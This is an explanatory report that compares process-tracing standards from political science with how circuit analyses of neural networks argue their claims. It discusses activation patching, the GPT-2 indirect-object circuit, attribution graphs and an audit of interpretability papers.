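# Case-study standards for evidence about neural network internals: process tracing and circuit analysis compared

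## What is a circuit analysis, and in what sense is it a case study?

A circuit analysis identifies the parts of a neural network responsible for one behaviour and explains what each part does. The behaviour is usually small, such as completing a sentence with the right name or comparing two numbers. Circuit analysis belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a network computes its output by examining the computation itself. The field exists because nobody writes that computation by hand, so there is no blueprint to consult. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

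Process tracing is a method from political science for testing explanations of a single event, for instance a government's decision to stay out of a war, against detailed evidence about the steps that led to it. Political scientists have debated for decades what the close study of one case can establish, and they have written down rules for it. Circuit analysts also argue from single cases, mostly without such rules. No published study appears to apply process tracing's tests to circuits, so this comparison is new, and neither field has yet endorsed or disputed the result.

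### How a transformer produces a prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and scores every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Nearly all the models that circuit analysts study are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits the text into tokens and converts each one into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a large model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

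Each layer performs two operations in turn, attention and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes both in a form that most later circuit work has adopted. A layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and each head moves information from one token's position to another's. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head might carry information from "Tower" to "in", where the model has to produce the next word. To do this, the head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, with the weights summing to one, and mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. Models often seem to retrieve facts in their MLPs.

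Both operations add their output to the vector that is already there:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, an analyst can split it into the contributions of individual heads and MLPs, which makes circuit analysis much easier.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities. If the logit for "Paris" exceeds the logit for "Rome" by 4, then "Paris" is about 55 times as probable, since e⁴ ≈ 55. A model's activations are all the intermediate numbers it computes on a given input. They change with every prompt,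 while the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A diagram of the whole computation would have a node for every head and MLP and an arrow wherever the output of one feeds into another. A circuit is a subset of those nodes and arrows that, according to the analyst, carries out a particular behaviour.

The nodes can also be features. A single neuron inside an MLP often responds to several apparently unrelated concepts, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons instead. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, for example a direction, whose strength predicts the presence of some concept and affects the model's behaviour towards it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, distinguishes neurons and heads, which are parts of the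 architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Its definition of a circuit includes the phrase "under specified interventions", so a circuit in this sense is always relative to some set of experiments, and two analysts who intervene differently may be describing different objects.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see what changes. The analyst can replace the component's activations with zeros or with their average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) considers the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Both methods are imprecise. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode that the sentence is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum.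 Ablating a component that carries any of this information can spoil the answer without showing the analyst which piece was lost.

Activation patching is more selective. The analyst copies a component's activations from one run of the model into another run on a slightly different prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs and illustrates it with prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The following table shows invented logits for an imaginary attention head.

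| Run | Prompt | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The Eiffel Tower is in | 15.0 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Corrupted | The Colosseum is in | 11.5 | 13.5 | −2.0 |
| Patched | The Colosseum is in, with one head's activations copied from the clean run | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.5 |

The score is the difference between the two logits. To express the effect of the patch as a share, the analyst divides the improvement it produced by the largest improvement one would normally expect:

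share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.75

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Here one head restores three quarters of the preference for "Paris", even though the prompt still mentions the Colosseum. Suppose patching a different head gives a difference of −1.7. This head restores 0.3 / 6.0, or 0.05, of the preference, so the analyst would probably leave it out of the circuit. Repeating this for every head and MLP shows which components matter for the contrast between the two prompts.

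An analyst can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions answer different questions. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Suppose a model needs both head A and head B to produce an answer. Restoring A alone does not recover the answer, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone destroys it. If either head is enough on its own, restoring A recovers the answer, and corrupting A has no effect because B still produces the answer. An analyst who runs only one of the two experiments can therefore miss a component that belongs to the mechanism.

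### Cases, mechanisms and process tracing

Political scientists use "case study" to mean several different things, and Gerring (2004), in *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?*, calls the term a "definitional morass". Gerring proposes that a case study examines one unit, such as a country, revolution, election or person, in depth to learn about a wider class of similar units. The article uses "case" more narrowly, to mean a unit observed at one point in time. Gerring's later book chapter, *What Is a Case Study Good For?*, calls the units cases and the wider class a population of cases. The rest of this report follows the later usage, which is closer to ordinary speech.

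Cross-case evidence compares a case with others, as when a researcher checks whether countries with a certain voting system have fewer ethnic conflicts. Within-case evidence comes from details of the case itself, such as what happened first, who knew what, and how one region differed from the next. Cross-case comparison is better for estimating a cause's average effect, while within-case evidence is better for finding the causal mechanism, meaning the intermediate steps that connect the cause to its effect.

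Process tracing is the most developed method for handling within-case evidence. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic if one explanation leads us to expect it and a competing explanation does not. Collier sorts such evidence into four kinds of test, according to how much passing or failing the test proves.

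A standard example is the question of why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that a moral prohibition is a necessary part of the answer. The main rival explanation is materialist and holds that leaders weighed only material considerations, such as military usefulness and the risk of escalation. Both explanations predict that the weapons would not be used, and both can account for the later decline in American reliance on them, so neither fact can decide between the two. Tannenwald therefore turns to the records of how officials reasoned. If the materialist explanation were complete, those records should contain only material considerations. If a taboo influenced the decisions, some officials should refer to it as a constraint or reject the weapons as simply wrong.

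The record on the Korean War contains both sorts of reasoning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the stockpile was small and that Korea offered few useful targets, as a materialist would expect. But Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, found the weapons "offensive to all morality". A State Department officer warned in November 1950 that an atomic attack would affect world opinion very differently from a conventional one, even if the military results were identical. This warning is harder to classify because a materialist can count bad publicity as another disadvantage, and Tannenwald concedes that public opinion may fit either hypothesis. She concludes only that an account without the taboo leaves part of the record unexplained, not that the taboo explains most of the non-use.

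### One model, one behaviour

Philosophers who compare mechanistic interpretability with another discipline have tended to choose biology. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend that AI researchers borrow the life sciences' strategies for discovering mechanisms, such as breaking a system down by function, locating each function and manipulating the parts experimentally. Case-study methodologists have given more attention to the next step, which is assessing how far evidence from one instance supports a given account of that instance.

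Gerring's definition fits circuit analysis fairly well, though Gerring did not apply it to networks. The unit is one trained model performing one behaviour, often on sentences built from one template. The best-known example studies how the small language model GPT-2 picks the indirect object of a sentence, using prompts that all resemble "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The prompt is the cause, the logits are the outcome, and the analyst tries to explain what the heads and MLPs do in between. The analyst uses activations as a nuclear historian uses memoranda, as within-case evidence for a claim about a mechanism.

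The definition of a case study covers quantitative and experimental work, such as circuit analysis, as well as a historian's work in an archive. Gerring points out that a single national survey can contain more observations than any comparison between countries and still be a study of one country. Similarly, when Zhang and Nanda re-examined the indirect-object behaviour, they averaged over 500 prompts, all within a single case, because they studied one model. Gerring applies this distinction between observations and cases to experimental and non-experimental work alike.

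Circuit analysis also relies on qualitative judgment for much of its argument. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it, describing what the components do, and validating the descriptions. The second step requires interpretation. In the indirect-object circuit, for instance, researchers named one group of heads "name movers", and Zhang and Nanda measured that these heads place on average 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. The label goes beyond this measurement. If people's names are the only proper nouns in the prompts, a head that moves only people's names would produce the same figure as one that moves proper nouns of every kind. Researchers have to decide which description to write down, and then which further prompts would show it to be mistaken.

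Choosing the examples is the other qualitative step, and it shapes the result before the analyst measures anything. In Heimersheim and Nanda's illustration, an analyst who contrasts the Colosseum with the Louvre will find components that handle the landmark. Contrasting the English sentence with its Italian translation will reveal components that handle language, and contrasting "in the city of" with "in the country of" will reveal those that select which attribute to recall. Filtering the data has a similar effect. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, uses the share-restored formula and keeps only prompt pairs whose clean score is positive and exceeds the corrupted score by more than 0.5. The filter is sensible because the fraction becomes meaningless when its denominator is close to zero, but it also limits the finding to prompts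 on which the model was already doing reasonably well.

A better objection is that some circuit analyses may not be case studies *of* anything. Gerring distinguishes a study, whose conclusions concern only the unit examined, from a case study, whose conclusions extend to a wider population, and attributes much of the confusion about single-unit research to writers who shift from one to the other. Gerring's example is *Essence of Decision*, a famous book whose subtitle names the Cuban missile crisis but whose main title suggests a broader subject, government decisions in general. Other models are irrelevant to an engineer who wants to repair a single deployed model, but the engineer still wants the repair to hold for untested prompts, and patching results apply only to the set of prompts from which they came. So a circuit analysis usually has two wider populations to consider, other inputs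 to the same model and other models, and a paper can be clear about one while leaving the other vague.

Political scientists have worked out explicit rules for three things that a circuit analyst also has to do. The first is testing evidence, which means deciding in advance what each possible result of an ablation or patching experiment would prove. The second is eliminating rival explanations, including the possibility that the analyst's own method produced the pattern. The third is generalization, which means saying which other prompts and models the finding is meant to cover and giving reasons to expect it to hold there.

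## How do circuit papers argue for their claims now?

Circuit analysts have no written rules of evidence, but their more careful papers follow a recognisable pattern. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies an indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, is a good example. Researchers still return to it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and model, partly so that its findings can be compared with a known circuit.

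### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John". Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them at random from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. They scored each prompt by the logit for the indirect object minus the logit for the subject. Over 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, probably because the 99.3% figure compares only the two names, while a stricter score also counts a prompt as a failure when some other word has the highest logit.

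To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its activations with their average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. No name appears twice in those sentences, so the average keeps the grammar but loses the information needed to solve the task.

Wang and colleagues claim that 26 heads carry out a simple procedure that gives the right answer: find all the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. They found the heads by working backwards from the output, mainly using path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. Path patching replaces a head's output with its output on a three-name sentence, but only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen destination. The other heads keep their original outputs, so the experiment isolates the head's direct effect on the destination.

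Only a few late heads mattered when the output logits were the destination. Three of them, the name movers, raised the logit difference and attended mostly to the indirect object, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. The researchers tested this by calculating what each head would output if it attended to a single name, then checking whether that name was among the five tokens the output favoured most. It was among them in over 95% of samples, against less than 20% for an average head. The test covered only names, but in a separate experiment on repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the heads in this family also promoted the correct next token, so "name mover" is probably too narrow a description.

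Two other heads lowered the score of the name they attended to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers reduce the model's loss when it predicts the wrong name, but they did not test this.

They then made the name movers' queries the destination, a query being the vector that determines which positions a head attends to. Four heads stood out. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the subject, so the researchers called them S-inhibition heads, with S standing for subject. These heads might carry the identity of the repeated name or its position in the sentence. To separate the two signals, the researchers patched in activations from six versions of the prompts, and a simple formula fits the six results with a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference:

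logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

Position is 1 when intact and −1 when reversed. Identity is 1 when intact, 0 when the signal comes from an unrelated name, and −1 when reversed. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the wrong name now scored higher than the right one, by almost as much as it had scored lower before. Position counts for more than twice as much as identity, which the three-step procedure gave no reason to expect.

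Tracing back once more led to the heads that supply the position signal. Duplicate token heads attend from the second mention of the subject to the first. Induction heads attend to the token just after the first mention, and depend on previous token heads, which pass information from each token to the next. Patching the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference. Altering the position signal in the duplicate token and induction heads had at least 88% of that effect, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8%.

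There is less evidence about individual heads at this end of the circuit. On random tokens, a duplicate token head should attend to earlier copies of the current token, and two of the three did. The third did not, but the researchers looked at its attention on ordinary text and kept it in the group as a "fuzzy" duplicate token head. They also list further checks they did not have time to run.

Wang and colleagues found the last group, the backup name movers, unexpectedly. They ablated all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They kept eight of these heads as backup name movers, using a cut-off they call arbitrary, and only four of the eight closely resemble the original name movers.

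| Group | Heads | Inferred role | Main evidence for the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Pass information about each token to the next position | Attention on random tokens |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal that a name has appeared before, and where | Attention on random tokens, for two of the three |
| Induction | 4 | Supply the same signal by another route | Attention and copying on repeated random tokens, for two of the four |
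| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers away from the subject | Name movers attend more to the subject after patching |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output | High copying score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to | High copying score with the sign reversed |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Replace the name movers when these are ablated | Larger direct effect after the ablation |

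### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit against three criteria. For faithfulness, they ablated every head outside the circuit and measured the logit difference again. It changed by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit reproduces 87% of the behaviour.

If a model contains two parallel circuits and either is enough on its own, an analyst who finds only one will still get a perfect score on a faithfulness test. The completeness criterion addresses this by removing the same set of heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit includes everything relevant, the two should deteriorate by similar amounts. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups such as the name movers. But an algorithm that searched for the most damaging sets found some for which the logit differences of the circuit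 and the model were up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain what the circuit was missing.

The minimality test is whether every head in the circuit is needed. A head passes if removing it matters once some set of other heads has been removed. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, but the standard is lenient because the researchers could choose a different set for each head. Two of the backup heads passed with a change from 0.45 to 0.41. Changes in either direction also count. One of the three name movers passed because removing it, after the other two were gone, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

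The paper compares its proposed circuit with a cruder one of 13 heads, which leaves out the negative and backup name movers and the fuzzy heads. The cruder circuit's logit difference is only 0.1 away from the full model's, which makes it more faithful than the proposed circuit. But removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that it was less complete. The search for damaging sets did not distinguish the two circuits, because both did badly.

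Wang and colleagues also used their account to predict that, if the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the indirect object as well should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, so that both names appeared twice. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition. It is much weaker evidence about which heads are involved, since any account based on repetition predicts the same errors, and the researchers concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit.

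The 26 heads are also only part of the mechanism. The researchers left the MLPs intact when they measured the circuit's performance. In a separate test, ablating every MLP after the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model chose the wrong name. So the study explains how heads move information between positions, but not the other necessary work that the MLPs do.

### Attribution graphs

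Attention heads are large units, and each may do several unrelated jobs. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that works with features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

The method starts by training a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. Only a small number are active at any time, and many respond to a recognisable concept. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model that is easier to read but only approximates the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test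 prompts, excluding those on which the original was very confident.

To study one prompt, the researchers add correction terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong and fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. The outputs now match exactly, though only for this prompt. An attribution graph is a diagram of the resulting computation. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the correction terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow is the activation of the feature it leaves, multiplied by the weight that connects it to the next:

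arrow strength = activation of source × connecting weight

A feature's total input is the sum of the arrows that arrive at it. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Then they read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label the features, and group related ones by hand.

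In one of the second paper's simplest cases, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained a group of Texas features between the Dallas features and those that promote the word "Austin", as well as a direct arrow from Dallas to "Austin", so both routes seemed to be present.

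Lindsey and colleagues treat such a graph as a hypothesis, because it describes the replacement model, and they test it by intervening on the original. Suppressing the Dallas features switched off the Texas features and changed the leading answers to other state capitals, Albany and Sacramento. In a stronger test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated features taken from prompts about other places. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that inserting the California features raised the probability of "Sacramento" to 97%, and inserting the Georgia features raised that of "Atlanta" to 78%. Inserting the China features gave "Beijing" a probability of 66%, but the researchers had to amplify them to eight times their normal activation, compared with twice for the two American states. If Haiku had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the Texas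 features should not have produced the matching capital each time. The experiment does not measure how much the direct route contributes without intervention.

The most discussed case concerns rhyme. Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, although they had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. With the line written up to "starving", suppressing the "rabbit" features there raised the probability of "habit" from 19% to 95%. When the model had written only "His hunger was", the same intervention changed the rest of the line to "a powerful habit". Intervening at other positions had no such effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, 70% of the time the model ended its line with a word that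 the researchers had inserted.

This is persuasive evidence against pure improvisation in the rabbit poem. It is less clear how common planning is, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may lack some of the relevant features, or that the model does not always plan.

### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and they call the published cases a biased sample. They chose their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions, but they did not preregister hypotheses or make a blinded comparison.

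They answer that the cases are existence proofs, meant to show that a mechanism operates somewhere. This is a reasonable defence of existence claims, since a biased sample can still prove that something exists if the evidence in the individual case is sound. But in the same introduction they also say that Haiku "routinely" reasons through several intermediate steps internally. That is a claim about frequency, which a handful of successful cases cannot support. Gerring's complaint about authors who shift between studying one unit and describing a population applies here too.

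Some of the interventions are also less independent than they look. The researchers hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that some effects before that layer will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the validation can be trivial, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. Not all of the outputs changed as predicted. Features for unfamiliar names had seemed to make Haiku decline to answer, but activating them in a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan did not produce a refusal. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

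Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs more systematically. They ablated features, compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned to the ablated features, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also perturbed the replacement model and the original model in the same way. The results were fairly similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers. A short link in a graph therefore deserves more confidence than a long chain of links.

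Attribution graphs also don't explain attention, because they hold the attention weights fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out why the model attended to that word. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where other heads attend, so an attribution graph would probably miss the central step. The earlier indirect-object study does explain attention, but it leaves the MLPs largely unexamined.

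### Case studies in 2026

Many analysts have since adopted this procedure, usually with transcoders for models that anyone can download. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses it to look for planning. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) applies it to how AI agents use stored information, and tests a feature by changing its activation and adding the resulting difference to the MLP's output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to a model that handles images as well as text, and human experts derive the final circuit from each graph. Researchers therefore still use judgment to get from the computed graph to the published explanation, as they did in 2022 when they decided which heads belonged together.

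*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues differently, starting from a neuroscience theory. The theory holds that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many brain processes can read. The paper draws five properties of such information from this theory. A person can report it in words, call it to mind deliberately, reason with it and apply it to many different tasks, and it accounts for only a small part of the brain's activity at any moment. The paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

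Gurnee and colleagues looked for a counterpart in language models by measuring how a small change in a model's activations at each layer affects the words it may produce now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives a direction in activation space for every token in the vocabulary. They chose these directions for satisfying the first property, then tested them for the other four, partly by intervening. Suppressing the directions left the model able to write fluently but impaired its more complex internal reasoning.

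They also derived a less obvious prediction. If a model reasons using representations of things it might say, then training it to state ethical principles when interrupted should improve its behaviour even when nobody interrupts it. The training had this effect, and ablating the new representations largely reversed it. This argument is closer to process tracing than those in most circuit papers, because the theory implies in advance what the researchers should find. The researchers still have some discretion over what counts as reasoning or flexible use in a language model.

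Outside experts influenced the study before publication. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers in May and June 2026, and write that the report changed during this time, partly in response to their queries. They mark the passages about findings made after their first draft, so readers can partly work out the order in which criticism and evidence arrived.

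### The case for qualitative evidence

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) argue that it would be premature for interpretability researchers to rely less on labelled diagrams and more on measurements. Their first reason is that a summary statistic is only as good as its connection to the property of interest, and in a young field nobody has established that connection. They compare inventing a metric and then measuring it very carefully to "Cargo-Cult Science", the physicist Richard Feynman's name for work that imitates the outward form of research. They report that while developing a method for finding features, they saw promising summary statistics, but realised these were misleading when they later inspected the features themselves.

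Their other reason is that a single number can help researchers choose between two well-defined theories, but is little help when they have not yet thought of the right one. A nineteenth-century physicist comparing explanations of the Sun's energy, for example, would not have considered nuclear fusion. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is often in this position, so researchers first need rich observations that can suggest new hypotheses.

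The indirect-object study supports the case for inspection. The cruder circuit scored higher on faithfulness than the better one, and the researchers had not thought of backup name movers until an ablation did not have the effect they expected. But the study also shows the limits of inspection, because an automated search for a large score revealed how incomplete the circuit was after more intuitive checks had suggested that nothing was missing.

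Olah and Jermyn accept that it is easy to fool oneself with qualitative research, and they propose a standard for it called the signal of structure. An observation is trustworthy when it contains a pattern too complex to be noise that cannot have come from the instrument or anything else besides the object being studied. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope. Even if Hooke had discarded hundreds of dull specimens, the cells would still have been real, so selecting the best examples does no harm in such a case. They contrast this with saliency maps, which are images meant to show which parts of a picture influenced a network. Some of these maps look highly structured only because the original picture was.

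The standard can justify the conclusion that something in the network produced a pattern, but most circuit papers claim more than that, because they also assign a function to each part. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge this limit in one of their own examples, the connections between curve-detecting neurons in an image model, where they allow that people could still dispute the interpretation. The structure in an attribution graph may also come from sources other than the model, including the prompt, the transcoder and the person who grouped the features. By the essay's reasoning, an analyst has to rule these out before treating the graph as a discovery about the network.

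### An audit of causal claims

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers make causal claims without listing their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to support a particular causal claim. For instance, patching supports a claim about a pathway only if the patch does not activate another, normally dormant pathway. They object in particular to papers that treat a good score for faithfulness or a similar measure as if it settled the causal question.

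Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part and four not at all. None contained what Lin and Liu count as a falsifiability test, although three included a partial analysis of how sensitive their conclusions were. Five papers treated a validation measure as causal support without caveats, and three did so with caveats. The other two, both mainly critiques of existing methods, distinguished validation from causal support.

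Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the counts cannot be read as rates for the field. In a larger audit, two coders independently coded 30 papers. Again, no paper had a section on identification assumptions, and between 19 and 26 used a validation measure instead, depending on how the coders' disagreements are resolved. Under the stricter rule for resolving them, all six papers on sparse autoencoders, which are feature-finding networks related to transcoders, made this substitution, compared with two of the seven on activation patching.

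The next table gives the agreement between the two coders. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judgment | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of causal claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Disclosure of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Falsifiability | 77% | 0.52 |
| Substitution of a validation measure | 77% | 0.43 |

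Agreement was weakest on disclosure, the subject of the exercise. Lin and Liu reply that this strengthens their case, since clearer papers would be easier to code, but the low agreement could equally mean that the coding rules are unclear. A later recoding of the same 30 papers matched the earlier disclosure decisions barely more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.08).

A more basic problem with the larger audit is that the coders saw each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area, but not its main text. An abstract has no room for a section on assumptions and would rarely mention one, so the coders would probably have counted zero out of 30 even if many of the papers had such a section. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they audited only what is most visible to readers, but they still present the zero as their most robust finding. The evidence about main texts comes almost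 entirely from the original ten papers.

One of those ten is the indirect-object study, and the audit's description of it contains errors. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but the circuit has 26, and the researchers patched every head in the model to find them. Lin and Liu also write that the researchers "never engaged with" the possibility of parallel pathways, but the researchers discovered backup heads that take over when the name movers fail, and they introduced the completeness criterion with an example of two parallel circuits. That criterion tests the first assumption on the audit's list for activation patching, that the circuit includes all the causal pathways. The researchers reported that their circuit failed the test. This seems to count as a falsifiability test, so the audit's figure should probably be one in ten.

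The complaint about disclosure does hold for this paper, because Wang and colleagues never list the conditions on which their causal claim depends. They report the backup heads in one section, the failed completeness search in another, and the size of the MLPs' effect in an appendix. Lin and Liu propose that authors gather such conditions in a numbered section and explain how their conclusions would change if one of them were false.

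## What do process tracing's four tests demand, and how does circuit evidence fare on them?

Even when a paper lists its assumptions, readers have to judge how much each result proves. Political scientists have four standard tests for this, which Stephen Van Evera named in 1997. Andrew Bennett later arranged them by whether an explanation has to pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it. Collier adapted Bennett's arrangement into the table below.

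| | Passing is not enough to establish the explanation | Passing is enough to establish the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation can survive without passing | Straw in the wind. Passing makes the explanation more plausible and slightly weakens its rivals. Failing slightly weakens it and slightly strengthens them. | Smoking gun. Passing confirms the explanation and substantially weakens its rivals. Failing somewhat weakens it and somewhat strengthens them. |
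| The explanation must pass to survive | Hoop. Passing keeps the explanation in contention and somewhat weakens its rivals. Failing eliminates it and somewhat strengthens them. | Doubly decisive. Passing confirms the explanation and eliminates its rivals. Failing eliminates it and substantially strengthens them. |

Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow that shatters his skull. The main suspect is Fitzroy Simpson, who had been hanging around the stable seeking inside information. Holmes concludes that Straker was trying to injure the horse so that it would lose a race, and that the horse kicked him.

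Straker's pocket contains a bill for expensive women's clothing that his wife knows nothing about. The bill suggests an affair and money trouble, which would give him a motive for fixing the race, but it is only straw-in-the-wind evidence. The dog's silence in the night is the same kind of evidence. It suggests that the dog knew the visitor, who could have been Straker or someone else.

Simpson was carrying a possible murder weapon, so he passes one hoop test and remains a suspect. But someone had drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton, and only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for curry that night. Simpson therefore fails a second hoop test, which eliminates him. The same clue is a smoking gun for the hypothesis that the plot began in the household, so the type of test depends on the explanation as well as the evidence.

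Collier combines clues from the story to get a doubly decisive result, because no single clue is doubly decisive. Hoop tests eliminate Simpson and Straker himself, who could not have struck his own head so hard, and several weaker clues point to the horse. Ricks and Liu (2018), in *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, warn that doubly decisive evidence is rare and that most of what researchers collect is straw in the wind. They recommend that researchers use hoop tests as the main way to dismiss rival explanations and write down what evidence they expect before collecting it.

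Collier also warns against treating the four categories as rigid. The surgical knife Straker had with him is a smoking gun if it is so unusual that he could only have meant to use it on the horse, but a straw in the wind if it is merely a little odd. The investigator has to decide which it is, using background knowledge about knives.

### What makes a test hard to pass

Van Evera thought that an explanation that passes a hoop test remains "in limbo". But Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, argues that passing supports an explanation in proportion to how rarely the required condition occurs. The economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen claimed that women have relatively high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If they are right, female literacy and life expectancy should be relatively high there, and both are. Few states in poor countries could meet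 this condition, so the fact that Kerala does is substantial evidence for the claim. If every Indian state met it, Kerala would pass whether or not the claim was true.

Mahoney applies similar reasoning to smoking-gun tests: the more common the missing trace is, the more failing the test counts against an explanation. Drèze and Sen also considered the hypothesis that people in Kerala consume few calories. They had no good data on calories, but widespread severe undernutrition would have confirmed it. Severe undernutrition is common in the rest of India and comparatively rare in Kerala, so its rarity there counts heavily against the hypothesis. The absence of a signed confession would mean much less, because signed confessions are rare.

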